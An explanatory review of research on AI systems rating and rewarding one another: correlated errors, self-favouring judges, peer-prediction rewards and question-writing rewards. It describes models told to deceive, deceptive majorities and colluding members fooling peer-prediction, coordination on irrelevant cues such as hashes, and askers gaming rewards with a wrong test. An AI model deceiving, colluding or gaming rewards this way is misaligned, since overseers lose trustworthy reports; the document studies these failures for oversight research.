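Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that chance would produce at each model's accuracy. Their measure for multiple-choice questions is

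κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, the average chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, for questions with k options, is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The first term covers agreement on right answers and the second covers chance agreement on wrong ones. Suppose two models with a₁ and a₂ at 0.8 answer questions with four options. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. Independent models would score 0.

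Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, leave out right answers altogether. They take the questions that both models got wrong and count how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
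| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Some pairs of models gave almost identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, like "24" in the clock question, but the chance figures are calculated as if all were equally tempting. Some of the excess therefore comes from the questions and not from anything peculiar to the models. That doesn't help a community, because if all its raters fall for "24", their average is wrong whatever the reason.

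### Better models share more errors

Both studies found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both tests they used, the more accurate models had more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of accuracy and origin. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which two models gave identical wrong answers, and a shared basic architecture added 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was higher by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM. As all the members of a community improve, they may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of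 those errors may be hard to catch by comparing members.

### Raters favour models like themselves

Shared mistakes also affect who gets the reward. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since models that resemble a good judge tend to be accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

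In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Kim and colleagues reproduced the pattern by using one model as the judge and treating its answers as the answer key. A wrong answer counts as right when the judge made the same mistake, and a right answer counts as wrong when the judge got the question wrong. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A rater that believes "24" penalises B in this way in the five-model example.

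Similarity of style may also matter. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites evidence that judges give higher ratings to text they find more predictable. Judges favour models from their own family less consistently. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards Claude's failures and GPT-6 Sol was more lenient towards GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 mini was harsher on GPT-4o, even though both are OpenAI models.

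Goel and colleagues' evidence is correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. But if similarity does raise scores, training answerers on a rater's scores would make them more likely to share its mistakes, and their agreement with the rater after that would be even weaker evidence that they are right.

### Looking inside the models

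A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, sometimes distinguish true from false claims better than its written answers do. Researchers read these activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on claims labelled true or false. If models fail in different ways internally, comparing probes might expose errors that comparing answers misses.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Two models' written verdicts both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for their probes. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the written verdicts, a difference within the margin of error. With a second kind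 of probe, the errors were clearly more correlated than those in the written verdicts.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without any labels, that models share some errors. They give each model two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and researchers can count it without knowing which claim is false.

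Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check confirms six shared errors. It misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim, and the check requires both models to contradict themselves.

On three of the datasets, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without labels, the check could certify only 2% to 11% as false. It also becomes less useful as models become more consistent, because a model that confidently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one never contradicts itself. A community that rewarded consistency could therefore eliminate the check's warnings without correcting the errors.

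### Different kinds of judge, the same errors

A judge with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges, which reason before giving a verdict, with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. All the judges applied the same criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other work that people had already rated.

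The researchers took 84 of each decision model's most confident errors and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts and the Decider's in 86.5%. If the errors had been independent, these rates would have been about 50% and 48%.

Some of these may not be real mistakes. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the human raters disagreed with one another, and the raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. The Decider is also less different from the LLM judges than it looks, since its developers built it from a language model and trained it partly on labels from an OpenAI model. Still, passing a decision model's uncertain cases to one of the three LLM judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

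### What diversity buys

Supporters of AI-only communities can reply that these panels weren't diverse enough. The easiest way to add diversity is to make copies of one model behave differently, but this achieves little. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that sampling more randomly changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Their closest test to assigning roles gave each member of a mixed team its own method for breaking down the problem. This reduced the error by 4.6%, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of methods tested. They didn't train members for different roles, which might work better.

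Discussion among members can even remove most of the disagreement that would warn of an error. In teams of five copies of a model, debate reduced the spread of the answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

Mixing developers lowers the correlation. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, it was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the second kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

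Mixed panels also rarely beat their best member. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Donghwan Kim tried every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on one test, 4.68% on another and 0.61% on the third. In every trio, some member was right on a question that the best one got wrong, but the other two usually outvoted that member.

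This comparison understates the benefit of mixing, because finding the best member requires an answer key, which a closed loop doesn't have. A typical member is the fairer comparison, and by that standard mixing helps. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures, and 99.8% of them had a lower error than the average of their members' single-model teams, with a median reduction of 6.3%. Josef Chen found that three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best of them by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Mixing developers is therefore a worthwhile precaution for a community that can't tell which member to trust, provided the members are about equally good.

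Choosing judges carefully can do more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with less accurate but less redundant ones. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy. But they needed human labels to identify the redundant judges.

The effect of different training data is harder to establish because none of these studies varied only the data. Goel and colleagues provide indirect evidence that different knowledge is useful in training. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and the larger model gained more when the two had made different mistakes beforehand. This relationship remained, but was much weaker, after they accounted for the difference in accuracy.

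A mixed community would also have to stay mixed. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If such training makes models more alike, training every member on the same ratings could gradually reduce the diversity that made the ratings worth averaging.

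## Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

An agreement reward is highest when every member gives the same answer, so members can earn it without reading the question. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules designed to avoid this by rewarding an answer for how well it helps predict other answers. If every member answers "24" to everything, an observer learns nothing new about the others from one member's answer, so that answer should earn no reward.

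### From product reviews to a truth serum

Economists developed these rules for people. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser wanted to pay for honest reviews of products whose quality nobody could check. In their example, half the products are good and half are poor. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. After a bad experience, a buyer should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A disappointed buyer who is paid for matching the next review can therefore expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

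Miller and colleagues instead turn each review into a forecast of somebody else's review. A good review produces a forecast that the other review has a 71% chance of being good, and a bad review lowers this to 54%. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other buyer actually reported. On average, the disappointed buyer receives

honest: 0.54 · ln 0.54 + 0.46 · ln 0.46 = −0.69

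lying: 0.54 · ln 0.71 + 0.46 · ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty pays more because it produces the forecast with the right probabilities. Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing the incentive.

Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The proof requires that whoever runs the system knows all the probabilities above, and that each buyer's experience changes the forecast. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a scheme for honest grading that failed the second condition. Its score didn't depend on what the grader had observed, so it couldn't reward honesty.

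Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need to know the probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The main part of the score is

ln (actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the respondents' predictions. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

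Suppose a quarter of a large community answers "22" to the clock question, and every member predicted that only 10% would. Each member who answered "22" earns ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.92, and each member who answered "24" earns ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.18. An agreement reward would have favoured "24". But the outcome depends on the predictions. If everyone had expected 40% to answer "22", the rule would also have favoured "24".

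There is some reason to expect right answers to be surprisingly common. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, mention the well-known question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is big and famous. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can often guess that others will get it wrong, but people who say yes may not expect much disagreement, so "no" can be more common than the crowd predicted.

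### Two members and one question

To illustrate how the reward works, say B and D answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely to be true. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so their answers match 68% of the time.

An observer who knows this gives D a 50% chance of answering yes before seeing B's answer, and a 68% chance after seeing B answer yes. B's reward is the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first, for whichever answer D actually gives:

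- If the answers match, B earns ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.307.
- If they differ, B earns ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.446.

The average is 0.68 × 0.307 − 0.32 × 0.446 = 0.066 nats, where a nat is a unit of information. This average is the mutual information between the two answers, which is how much one answer reveals about the other.

If both members always answer yes, the observer is certain of D's answer before seeing B's, so B earns ln(1/1) = 0. With an agreement reward, both members would earn the reward every time, while honest members would earn it only the 68% of the time that their answers match.

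B also gets a negative average reward if it lies while D is honest and the observer expects honesty from both. The average is −0.069 if B always answers yes and −0.205 if it reverses every answer.

But the reward depends on what the members have in common, whether or not it is true. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their answers match 77.6% of the time and the honest reward more than doubles, to 0.161, even though the members are no more accurate.

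### Scoring free text with a weak model

The observer needs probabilities, but no table of them exists for texts such as essays about Rome. Lu and colleagues proposed using a language model, which can estimate how likely one text is given another. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used this approach to evaluate and train language models.

Their method has three roles. The source is the answerer whose work receives the score, the target is another answerer, and the expert is a separate model that predicts the target's answer. Every answerer takes a turn as source and as target. For each combination, the procedure is:

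1. Show the expert three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, then the new question with the source's answer.
2. Calculate the probability that the expert gives to the exact text of the target's answer.
3. Repeat the calculation without any of the source's answers.
4. Subtract the logarithms:

score = ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

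A long answer has a tiny probability in both cases. If the source's answer raises it from e⁻²⁰⁰ to e⁻¹⁹⁰, the score is 10.

The expert never decides which answer is better, so it doesn't have to be as capable as the answerers. On the Rome question, B's short, accurate account might help the expert predict the cause that D names. C's made-up quotation would help only if other members repeated it. For the same reason, a point that no other member makes earns nothing even if it is correct, which is a serious drawback for a community meant to produce new ideas.

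To turn scores into training data, Qiu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

### What Qiu and colleagues prove

The first theorem assumes that each answerer has one private answer and that all the answerers and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of private answers is. Under these assumptions, if everyone answers honestly and the experts report their true probabilities, nobody can raise their own average reward by changing strategy alone, and no other equilibrium gives any member a higher average reward.

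The reason is that processing an answer can't add information to it. A member that reverses, simplifies or disguises its private answer can at best preserve what that answer reveals about the others. The proof covers only lies like these, which a member produces by applying some rule to its own private answer.

Models with different training data won't have identical beliefs, so the second theorem drops that assumption. It requires the beliefs of the answerers and experts to be independent draws from the same population, and it limits how much they can vary. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium: with probability 1 − δ, no member can gain more than ε by deviating alone. This holds if the numbers of answerers and experts are both at least

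(16K/ε) · ln(K/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. K is the sum of two limits, one on how much one private answer can change the probability of another, and one on how much members' beliefs about the same answer can differ. Both limits are measured as logarithms of ratios.

In the two-member example, the first limit is 0.446. If K is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives 800 × ln 90, or about 3,600 answerers and as many experts. Free text of up to about a thousand characters allows so many possible answers that the formula gives about 4 million of each, even if K stays at 0.5. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the method worked in experiments with only a few models. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that diversity helps in principle than for estimating how large a real community should be.

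### Repairing a model trained to deceive

To test the reward in training, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers chosen by peer prediction, with SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth of the size, as the only expert. The questions came from a collection of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

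The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on pairs chosen by an LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that a very weak model can help to repair a stronger one, but the conditions were favourable. The participants were four copies of Llama, and only one was told to deceive. The training pairs were also fixed in advance, so the model couldn't learn over many rounds what the expert rewarded by mistake, as the answerers did in the longer experiments with rating rewards. Peer prediction had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive, so the results show more clearly that it can restore an ability than that it can create one.

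### When a weaker expert works better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest copies of a model from copies told to give false but convincing answers. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the answerers were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and generally worked better as the size gap widened.

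Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out much of the answer and gains little from reading the source. A weak expert relies on the source more, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and receives a lower score. For example, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, while one with 3 billion did so on only 44%.

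If this pattern holds, a fixed expert, unlike a fixed rater, could remain useful as the members improve. But deliberate deception is in some ways easier to detect than ordinary mistakes. The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
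| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

The correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. Still, with the largest expert, the higher-scoring answers were less likely to be correct. Picking the strongest available expert would therefore have made the reward worse. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method needs some trusted labels.

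How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each subject area, the correlation between them was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These results give little reason to trust the method's score for an essay on Rome, for example.

Some of the method's success could come from honest answers resembling one another and outnumbering deceptive ones. To check this, Qiu and colleagues ran some tests with models from different families and others with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weaker experts still did better. The same pattern appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

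A deceptive majority was harder to handle. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once there were two or more of them. A smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover participants who deceive alone but not those who collude.

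### Coordinating on something irrelevant

Members can collude without a secret agreement. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. If all the students grade by length, their grades will predict one another very well.

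In the two-member example, suppose B and D both see the same fair coin flip, which has nothing to do with the question, and answer yes on heads and no on tails. The observer doesn't see the coin but has learned that their answers always match. Before reading B's answer, the observer gives D a 50% chance of answering yes. After reading it, the observer is certain of D's answer. B earns ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 nats, ten times the honest reward. Two members who were always right would also earn 0.693 nats on this question.

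Qiu and colleagues' first theorem doesn't rule this out, because an answer based on the coin carries information from outside a member's private answer, so it isn't a disguised version of that answer.

An observer that never updates its assumptions doesn't solve the problem. The next table compares an observer that knows how the members behave with one that always assumes they are honest and 80% accurate.

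| What both members do | Answers match | Reward if the observer knows | Reward if the observer assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 68% | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Reverse their honest answers | 68% | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Always answer yes | 100% | 0 | 0.307 |
| Follow a shared coin | 100% | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The observer has to learn the members' habits to stop rewarding constant answers, but learning them also increases the reward from the coin. Qiu and colleagues' expert can learn some of these habits from the three earlier questions in its prompt.

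Gao and colleagues prove that the problem affects every "universal" mechanism, meaning one that works for any group of three or more without advance information about how the members' observations are distributed. If such a mechanism pays members based only on their reports, then in some situations honesty is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If honest work also takes effort, then in some situations every member would be better off in an equilibrium where they report something irrelevant.

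The proof starts with two kinds of observation, A and B, that members could report in equilibrium, where A pays at least as well as B. Payments depend only on the reports, so they stay the same even if A is irrelevant and B is what the designer wants to know. If A takes no effort to observe and B does, members prefer A even when the two pay equally.

The theorem shows that bad equilibria exist, but not that members will reach them. Gao and colleagues report that people answered truthfully in some experiments but coordinated on uninformative answers in another.

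### Would language models find the coin?

The argument depends on a shared signal that members can observe with little effort, and a community of models has many. Every member reads the same question, so its length, its wording or the first number in it could replace the coin. Gao and colleagues point out that members can get a uniformly distributed signal by hashing an item's description, which means using a fixed calculation to turn the text into a seemingly random number. The high rate of identical wrong answers among models suggests that members with common training data may also react to the same surface features without communicating.

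In practice, the signal is unlikely to be completely irrelevant. Models might share a preference for the answer that sounds most familiar, and that answer is often right. Accuracy would then decline without falling to chance, so the problem would be less extreme than in the coin example but harder to notice.

The premise that honest work takes effort applies less well to models than to students. A student would rather not read the essay, but a model has no reason to avoid a longer chain of reasoning unless its reward includes a penalty for length. The objection still holds without this premise, because using the coin earns a higher reward than honesty in the example even if neither takes effort. Training may also reinforce a simple habit more easily than an ability to reason correctly.

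The remaining premise, that the mechanism has no outside knowledge of what useful answers look like, is partly false for Qiu and colleagues' method. The expert is a language model that has already learned a lot about how people write and argue, so an honest explanation can help it from the start. An arbitrary code helps only if the expert can learn it from the examples in its prompt.

### Replies to the objection

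Qiu and colleagues can first reply that coordination is difficult in large, diverse pools. If one member starts answering by a coin flip while everyone else is honest, it earns no reward, because its answers no longer help predict theirs. Following the coin is rewarded only if enough peers follow the same one.

Suppose a member's reward is its average over all its peers, and the expert knows each peer's habits. If a share c of the peers follow the coin, another member earns 0.693c by following it and 0.066(1 − c) by being honest. Following the coin therefore gives the higher reward once c exceeds about 9%. If members are right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the honest reward rises to 0.379(1 − c) and the threshold to 35%, so a community of more capable members is better protected. The threshold share is the same for communities of any size, so in a larger community more members must switch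 before following the coin gives the higher reward.

Diversity helps only if it makes members respond to different cues. Models from ten companies still read the same question, so they may all respond to the same cues in it. Copies of one model provide even less protection because training changes them all at once, and the guarantee covers only a single member deviating alone.

Another reply is to give little credit for information that takes little effort to produce. For reviews of scientific papers, Lu and colleagues used a synopsis-based method that rewards a review only for what it adds to a prediction that already takes the paper's abstract into account, so repeating the abstract raises the score little. They tested it by replacing human reviews with ones written by two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Human reviews scored highest on average and GPT-3.5's scored lowest, and taking the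 abstract into account increased the penalty for the model-written reviews.

Qiu and colleagues' expert sees the question when making both of its predictions, which has a similar effect. If the expert can work out the coin's result from the question, it can predict the target's answer without the source's answer, so the source gets no reward. But a very small expert may miss a subtle cue, and the larger experts that might recognise it were worse at identifying correct answers.

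The community could also make the rewards add up to a constant, so that members can't all gain by colluding. Miller and colleagues propose this for human reviewers, along with choosing at random whose report to compare and looking for suspicious patterns. GRPO has a similar effect when it subtracts the group's average reward. A constant total removes the shared gain from switching to the coin, but it doesn't help a group that already follows the coin, because a lone honest member still gets the lowest score. Such a group needs a reward from outside to break the pattern, and Gao and colleagues show that occasional checks against trusted grades can work without peer prediction.

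### An equilibrium is not a training result

If honesty is an equilibrium, no member of an honest group can gain by changing its behavior alone. This doesn't guarantee that training, which starts from other behavior, will lead to honesty. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studied this problem with two simulated learners, Alice and Bob, who repeatedly answer yes-or-no questions.

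Their main results concern the correlated agreement mechanism, which pays a member 1 when its answer matches another member's answer to the same question and subtracts 1 when their answers to two different questions match. In the 80% example, honest members earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average, while members who always answer yes earn 1 − 1 = 0.

Under any mechanism that bases each payment on a fixed number of recent rounds, learners can meet a standard test of good learning, doing about as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, and still never become honest. In the proof, Alice and Bob follow a sequence of answers that does not depend on the questions.

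The other result is more encouraging. Feng and colleagues prove that under correlated agreement, certain learners that choose strategies based on past rewards will settle on either both answering honestly or both reversing their answers. The more reward honesty has brought, the more often both learners use it, so early success reinforces itself. Reversal counts as a success because it can't be distinguished from honesty using the reports alone, though one extra fact, such as which answer is more common, is enough to tell them apart.

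That proof covers two learners with four options: tell the truth, reverse it, always say yes or always say no. It doesn't cover following a coin, which would earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with a fresh coin for each question, nearly three times the honest reward. Nobody has proved a comparable result for language models, which can learn far more than four strategies.

Experiments have to fill the gap, and one recent result shows that equilibrium properties can be poor predictors of what training does. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used Prelec's truth serum as a reward in GRPO to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model received a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then wrote a group of responses. Each response gave an answer and predicted what share of the group would choose "true".

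After this training, which used no answer key, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, about the same as after training with correct answers.

Mytsyk and colleagues then tried other peer-prediction rules under which honesty is also an equilibrium. Two versions of a "robust" truth serum did not reduce sycophancy, although one shares the original's guarantee that the honest equilibrium is rewarded at least as well as other equilibria. Peer Truth Serum, a simpler rule without that guarantee, did reduce it. The original rule and Peer Truth Serum both give larger rewards for rarer answers, and Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that this is why they worked. They call this a conjecture because they tested only four rules on one dataset.

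Like other rewards, the truth serum can't favour one answer over another when the whole group agrees. It also rewards the model for reporting what it believes, not for being correct, so a sincere "24" would count as honest. The model in this experiment probably knew many of the answers it abandoned under pressure, and training taught it to keep them.

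## Rewarding good questions

Agreement, ratings and peer prediction all reward answers, but an open-ended community also has to write its own questions. The answerer learns nothing from questions that are too easy or have no answer, because every attempt earns the same reward. It also learns less from a good question each time the asker repeats it with new numbers. Developers reward the asker for avoiding such questions, but they use different formulas to define a good one.

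### Puzzles that all but one can solve

In *Self-Generated Culture*, Fleuret (2024) tested the idea that competition drives abstract thinking. Fleuret reasoned that a group of models trying to outdo one another might develop a rich shared culture. The models were small GPTs (the type of network behind ChatGPT) with 37 million parameters each, and the culture consisted of picture puzzles.

Each puzzle has two pictures on a grid of 6 by 8 cells. In the original puzzles, three coloured "birds" fly in straight lines and bounce off the edges. A model sees the first picture and draws the second, or sees the second and draws the first. The experiment repeats four steps:

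1. Fleuret picks the model with the lowest test accuracy and trains it on 250,000 puzzles.
2. If that model's accuracy rises above 97.5%, the group starts writing new puzzles. One model generates both pictures, and all the others try to solve the puzzle in both directions.
3. The group keeps the puzzle only if all the other models but one succeed.
4. After 1,000 new puzzles have joined the training set, Fleuret measures every model's accuracy again. New puzzles never make up more than half of the training data.

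The new puzzles had patterns that the original ones lacked: more birds, birds with new shapes, and birds that partly hid one another. Fleuret shows these in pictures but doesn't count them or compare the results with those of a group that kept puzzles at random. The experiment shows that a group of AI models using the selection rule can invent new patterns, but not how much the rule contributed.

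The rule favours puzzles that are hard but not too hard. Suppose each of four solvers independently succeeds with probability s. The chance that exactly three succeed is 4s³(1 − s), which is 0 when s is 0 or 1, 0.25 when s is 0.5, and highest, at 0.42, when s is 0.75.

Solving in both directions matters because a model could otherwise make a puzzle hard by adding random specks to the first picture. If the specks had no effect on the second picture, they might confuse one solver and get the puzzle accepted. But nobody could work out the specks from the second picture, so the puzzle would fail in reverse. Fleuret suspects that few problems work in both directions. The clock question doesn't, because many other questions also have the answer "22".

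Fleuret expects the rule to help models catch up with one another. If one model misses a cue that the others use, puzzles that depend on the cue will pass, and training on them will teach that model the cue. But the rule would spread a mistake shared by most of the models in the same way. If A wrote the clock question with "24" as its answer, and three of four solvers agreed, a one-way version of the rule would keep the question and train the dissenter to change its answer from "22" to "24".

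### Formulas based on success and agreement

Later systems give the asker a reward that depends on how the answerer does over several attempts.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both write and solve programming tasks, and ran the programs to get the right answers. The model received what they call a learnability reward for each task it wrote. This reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solve the task, except that it is 0 when every attempt fails.

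Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had no answer key, so they used the split in the votes. The answerer makes ten attempts, and p is the share that gives the most common answer. The asker's reward is

1 − 2·|p − ½|

which is highest when half of the attempts agree.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version for arithmetic and algebra. The answerer makes four attempts, and the asker earns 1 if the most common answer appears more than once but not every time, and 0 otherwise.

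In J-Zero, the asker's reward is 1 minus the average score that the rater gives to the answers, so lower scores mean a higher reward. Chu and colleagues also subtract a repetition penalty taken from R-Zero. A program groups questions that share much of their wording, and the penalty for each question equals its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 16, a question unlike any other loses 1/16, or about 0.06, and four near-copies lose 0.25 each. The reward for a properly formatted question can't fall below zero, but a badly formatted one gets −1 minus the penalty.

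The table applies these formulas to three questions. It leaves out the repetition penalties and assumes that J-Zero's rater gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones.

| Rule | Solved by 0% of attempts | Solved by 50% | Solved by 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleuret (chance of keeping the puzzle, with four solvers) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
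| J-Zero | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

None of the rules reward a question that everyone solves, but they differ on one that nobody solves. J-Zero gives it the highest reward, and Absolute Zero gives it nothing. In R-Zero, the reward depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If all ten attempts give the same wrong answer, the asker earns 0. If they split evenly between two wrong answers, it earns 1, and if all ten are different, it earns 0.2.

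Absolute Zero's reward formula pushes the asker towards questions that can be solved, but only rarely. A question solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9, which is more than a question solved in half of the attempts earns.

### No answer, two answers or a coin toss

A question can be hard for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. Consider three bad questions:

- "How many people crossed the Tiber on the day Caesar died?" Nobody knows, and ten attempts give ten different numbers.
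- "How many times do the hands of a clock overlap?" The question doesn't give a period, so half of the attempts answer "11", for 12 hours, and half answer "22", for 24.
- "I have just tossed a coin. Was it heads or tails?" Half of the attempts say heads.

For Absolute Zero, the table shows what the formula alone would give if the answer key listed "22" and "heads". For J-Zero, it shows the result if the rater scores good answers at 0.9 and bad ones at 0.1.

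| Rule | Unanswerable | Ambiguous | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero (formula alone) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R-Zero | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-Questioning Language Models | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| J-Zero | 0.9 if the rater marks down guesses | 0.5 if the rater accepts only one reading | 0.9 if the rater marks down guesses |

Under R-Zero's formula, no question earns more than a coin toss. Under J-Zero's, the question about the Tiber earns almost the maximum.

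Absolute Zero runs every proposed program before using it and penalises the asker if the program crashes. It also runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. If a program returned the result of a single coin toss, this second check alone would let it through half of the time, because two tosses match that often.

R-Zero trains the answerer only on questions where three to seven of the ten attempts agree. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed. This filter removes the Tiber question but keeps the ambiguous clock question and the coin toss, because both split the votes evenly.

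J-Zero chooses the answerer's training questions separately. It samples a large pool of questions and keeps those whose answers have the most widely spread scores. If every guess about the Tiber scores 0.1, the spread is zero and J-Zero drops the question. The asker still earns a high reward for it, so the asker's training can favour questions that J-Zero later discards.

When the asker in Self-Questioning Language Models writes a programming problem, it also writes five tests for the solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the answerer's program passes some of the tests but not all. An asker could therefore earn the full reward for an easy problem by writing one incorrect test, because a correct program would then pass only four of the five.

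### Difficulty, uncertainty and learnability

These failures arise because the formulas measure the wrong things. J-Zero's measures difficulty, or how badly the answerer does, and R-Zero's measures uncertainty, or how much the answers vary. A community needs to measure learnability, or how much the answerer would improve by training on the question.

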